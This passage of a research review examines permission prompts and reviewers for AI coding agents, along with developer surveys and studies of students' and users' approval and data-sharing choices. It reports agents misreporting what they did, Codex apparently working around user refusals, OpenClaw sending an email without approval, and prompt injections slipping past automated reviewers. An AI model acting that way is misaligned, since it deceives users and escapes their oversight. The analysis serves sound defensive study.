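| Latest Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The result for Claude provides little evidence about auto mode, because the attacks almost never worked even with permission checks off, so there was hardly anything for the reviewer to catch. For Codex, the attack success rate was more than two-thirds lower with Auto-review than with full access. However, full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference.

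A rate of 0% also doesn't mean that the agents are immune. Ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent tests. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with about 4% of such attacks getting through. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tailored to the newer models might do better.

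The comparison between companies also calls for caution, because the firm used its own browser connection and didn't test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the models more than the complete products. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

No users took part, so the test can't show whether auto mode stops more attacks than a person would. Claude with permission checks off resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer, which suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of mode.

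A second outside test shows the reviewer's own performance more clearly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while improving the reviewer, but the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of the separate set, the new one would miss about 8%.

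### Actions users should still review

Anthropic's advice has become less restrictive as auto mode has spread. With the March preview, it still recommended isolated environments. In the August announcement, it didn't repeat that recommendation but still told users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues say that their testers misled it into approving commands and that it offers no guarantee of security. It also can't stop harmful actions that never leave the sandbox, because it doesn't review them.

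A user who wants to follow Anthropic's advice has to decide beforehand which actions to review. She can tell the agent not to deploy anything until she has looked at it, and the reviewer should then block attempts to deploy before then. But Anthropic warns that in a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and lose that instruction. An "ask" rule is more dependable because it prompts her even in auto mode, though it matches the text of a command, and the agent may be able to do the same thing with a different command.

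Showing prompts only for a few important actions might help people take the prompts seriously, but neither company has shown that it does. A useful experiment would test people who normally work in auto mode and see a prompt only before a production change. It would have to include both harmless and dangerous changes, because someone who rarely sees a prompt might reject every change that triggers one.

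## What developers and other users say about their permission decisions

According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, but the data don't include their reasons. A developer who approves 50 in a row may have read them all, may be working where a bad action can do no harm, or may be rushing to meet a deadline. Interviews and surveys can help explain these approvals if people know their own reasons and report them honestly.

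### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used coding agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

Some developers worked hard to set limits before a task, including one who kept a list of things the agent must never delete, but another left the default settings alone. Many then agreed a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. Few watched the agent work, and most relied on reviewing the result. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small. On production software, the agent often finished within a minute, so there was little to watch. Correcting it partway through was also unreliable, and one developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

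An approval prompt therefore appears at the stage when these developers paid the least attention. It makes the agent wait for an answer, but the person answering may plan to check everything later.

Reviewing the result was tiring too, because the developers hadn't written the code and had to look through it again after every correction. They used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
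- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries and code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work.

Some of these shortcuts are known to fail. Agents in the study by Zhou and colleagues sometimes did something other than what they reported, and in *Looks Fine to Me* people often accepted defective code that had passed the required checks. One of the 17 developers had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he was "not a judge of Go" but had read every line "and they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents may catch a random mistake, but the same prompt injection could mislead both.

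The developers used these shortcuts more for some kinds of work than for others. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Light checking can therefore be a sensible choice, but an approval log wouldn't show what kind of work was being approved.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers tried to recruit more widely, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements and competition. The other five participants described similar experiences, but five people are too few to show whether habits differ between companies. Most participants worked at firms that could afford generous use of agents. Participants mostly delegated short tasks, and people who leave an agent running for hours may oversee it differently.

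The four forms of oversight partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work.

### When practitioners read a prompt closely

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about approval prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The other eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

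The table shows how the 107 said they handled prompts. The percentages add up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About 77% of participants said they checked more carefully when an action would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when they hadn't expected the request. Thirty-one percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

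A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and eventually "I stopped caring". Others said there were too many requests to read, or that stopping to answer them defeated the purpose of using an agent. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something," one complained.

Deadlines had a similar effect. One developer said that when he had three hours to deliver something, he decided not to read any of the agent's work and to release the result if it worked when he tested it. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. Time pressure may therefore lead to careless approval even with shorter sessions or fewer prompts.

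About 32% of respondents also said they oversaw an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 57% said they were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. An agent's past reliability is a reasonable guide to how often it will make ordinary mistakes, but a poor guide to how it will handle prompt injection.

Several interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, and 82% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Whether granting it is safe depends on what the sandbox blocks. A sandbox may protect the rest of the computer but still let the agent send the project's files to someone else.

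### What people refuse and what they want to see

Most respondents said they would never allow access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%) or root access (56.1%), which lets a command change almost anything on the computer. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely, but 69.2% were less likely to approve it than other requests.

Almost everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable granting read-only access, but most people also said they would never allow access to sensitive data. Reading a password file is read-only, so a prompt that describes it that way could reassure users who would otherwise refuse. To refuse access to sensitive data, users need to know exactly what the agent would read.

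People may also be less strict in practice than they say. Yan's participants, who didn't work in software, often approved the kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. Developers might stick to their limits more consistently, but the survey can't show whether they do.

A user who refuses a request may not know whether the agent is complying. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but continued the task, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user might mean "don't read my password file" or "don't attempt anything that needs my password".

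The experiments count a denial as a success, but if a real agent then reached the same harmful result by another route without asking, the unsafe approval rate would understate the harm. Researchers could test this by letting the agent continue after a denial and recording what it does next.

When asked what they wanted from these tools, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting logs of the agent's activity, 56.1% chose finer control over permissions, and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or only partly read the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. A longer log might be useful after something went wrong, but many people wouldn't read it beforehand.

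Salerno and colleagues instead recommend making the important parts easier to find. They also suggest that a prompt should show whether and how the user can undo an action. This would be a useful preview of the consequences, since deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy. They didn't test whether showing this would change people's decisions.

### Why surveys cannot measure missed attacks

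People's accounts of how careful they are can be hard to reconcile. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. So at least 24 of the 107 respondents said they paid close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. Some may have meant that they configured their settings carefully, or that they looked closely only at risky requests.

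Seventy-three percent of the 115 survey respondents thought they fully understood what their agents did, but nearly half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate their understanding. The survey drew on the researchers' contacts and online groups, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

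More fundamentally, people can't report an attack they never noticed. Someone who approved an injected action and saw nothing go wrong would remember it as a normal approval. Confidence doesn't solve this, since people in Li and colleagues' experiment who felt confident about spotting problems noticed no more attacks than those who didn't feel confident. A survey can therefore estimate how many people say they approve by default, but not how many harmful actions they approve. Measuring that requires permission prompts whose correct answers the researchers already know.

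The reasons people give can still help researchers design such tests. For example, an experiment could give half its participants a tight deadline and count how many dangerous commands each group approves. If the interviewees are right about time pressure, the rushed group should approve more.

### Students who wanted the agent to ask

Agents that act without asking can bother people even when the work goes well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, email and other software. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but they had little or no experience delegating actions to an agent. The tasks used documents and an email account set up for the study.

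After each task, the students rated how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
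| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right assignment to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first much more for the email than for any other task, including the one with the highest stakes. The researchers conclude that people object most when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't explain the loss of trust.

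The evidence for the role of irreversibility is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers classed the assignment task as irreversible, but the agent only said which file to submit and didn't submit it, so the student could still check the answer. The email task was the only one in which the agent took an action that reached another person, so the result may reflect the difference between giving advice and taking action rather than irreversibility. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways and propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately.

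The study calls the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job well. All 20 students complained that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have let a person review the text first. Eight were also surprised that the agent created a schedule file without mentioning it, although they found the schedule useful.

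Lack of permission may be only part of the explanation. Students also gave the email the lowest success rating, so some may have trusted the agent less because they disliked what it wrote. They were asked to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first outside action they saw this agent take.

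The study shows that these students wanted an approval prompt, but it couldn't test how well they would use one because their version of OpenClaw sent the email without a preview. A student might read her first email to a professor closely but stop checking the drafts by the fiftieth.

### Predicting what someone would share

An agent could ask less often if it learned from a user's earlier answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested this using the permanent and one-time data-sharing choices of 203 people recruited in the US through Prolific. The researchers wrote 65 requests, such as booking a flight, covering eight areas of life and 21 tools.

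How often people withheld data depended heavily on its type. When a task needed a child's name, people withheld it 65.1% of the time, and they withheld passport information 54.0% of the time. They almost always shared meeting details.

Decisions also varied by area of life. People refused permanently in 2.9% of cases involving entertainment and 16.9% of those involving finance. Preferences varied within an area as well. For travel requests, people chose "always share" 50.8% of the time for a weather tool but 17.8% for cloud storage, where the agent would retrieve documents such as passport scans.

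People under 25 chose "always share" somewhat more often than people over 55 (35.0% compared with 25.5%). People who were more familiar with AI also chose it more often. These are correlations, so they don't show that using AI makes people more willing to share.

The researchers then built a model to predict each person's choices:

1. One part of the model looks for people who made similar choices in the past and uses their answers to predict what this person would do. Shopping sites recommend products in much the same way.
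2. A language model receives the most confident of these predictions, together with the person's own earlier choices, age group, education, sex and attitudes to AI and privacy.
3. The language model predicts whether the person would share the data and gives a confidence score.

The model correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 choices. People had agreed to share data in 69.3% of them, so a rule of always sharing would have been right that often. Without a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that rule, but it would have shared far less data that people wanted to withhold. Adding a person's answers to one to four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

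Even with the full history, the model would have shared the data in about 350 of the 2,319 cases where people had refused. It could avoid some mistakes by deciding only the cases where it was very confident. It was right in 94.4% of those cases, but they made up only 25.9% of the total, and the rest were left to the user.

Accuracy also varied with the type of data. The model was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, which it withheld in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them. Withholding them in error would cause more interruptions or failed purchases, but not a loss of privacy.

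The test was easier than real use in that it included only answers of "always" or "never", although people had chosen a one-time answer more than half the time. The 85.1% figure covers only cases where people had a settled preference, and the model may do worse when the right answer depends on the occasion.

### Why a correct prediction can be unsafe

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose, whether or not that choice was wise. People in this study shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required it. In those cases, a system that predicted every choice correctly would score 100%, while one that protected users by always refusing to share the data would score only about 22%.

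The prediction test also seems to have used only data that the tasks needed, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a tool that requested more data than necessary.

A model that learns from similar users can spread their common mistakes. If most people like a given user share too much with a certain tool, the model will tend to predict that this user would too. The language model usually followed these predictions even when they were wrong.

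A user's own approval history can be just as misleading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. A model trained on those approvals would keep approving the same things after the deadline had passed.

Attacks create a further problem because the model's confidence measures how predictable the user's answer is, not how safe it is to share the data. The model bases its prediction on the user's request, the type of data and the name of the tool, and all three could look the same after an attacker took control of a travel-booking tool. The model might then be very confident that the user would share her passport details, so she would never see a prompt.

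A safety check can't replace a user's preferences. A tax program may have a legitimate need for her social security number and handle it securely, but she is still entitled to refuse. An agent that answers permission requests for its user would therefore have to check both whether she would agree to the request and whether the request is what it appears to be.
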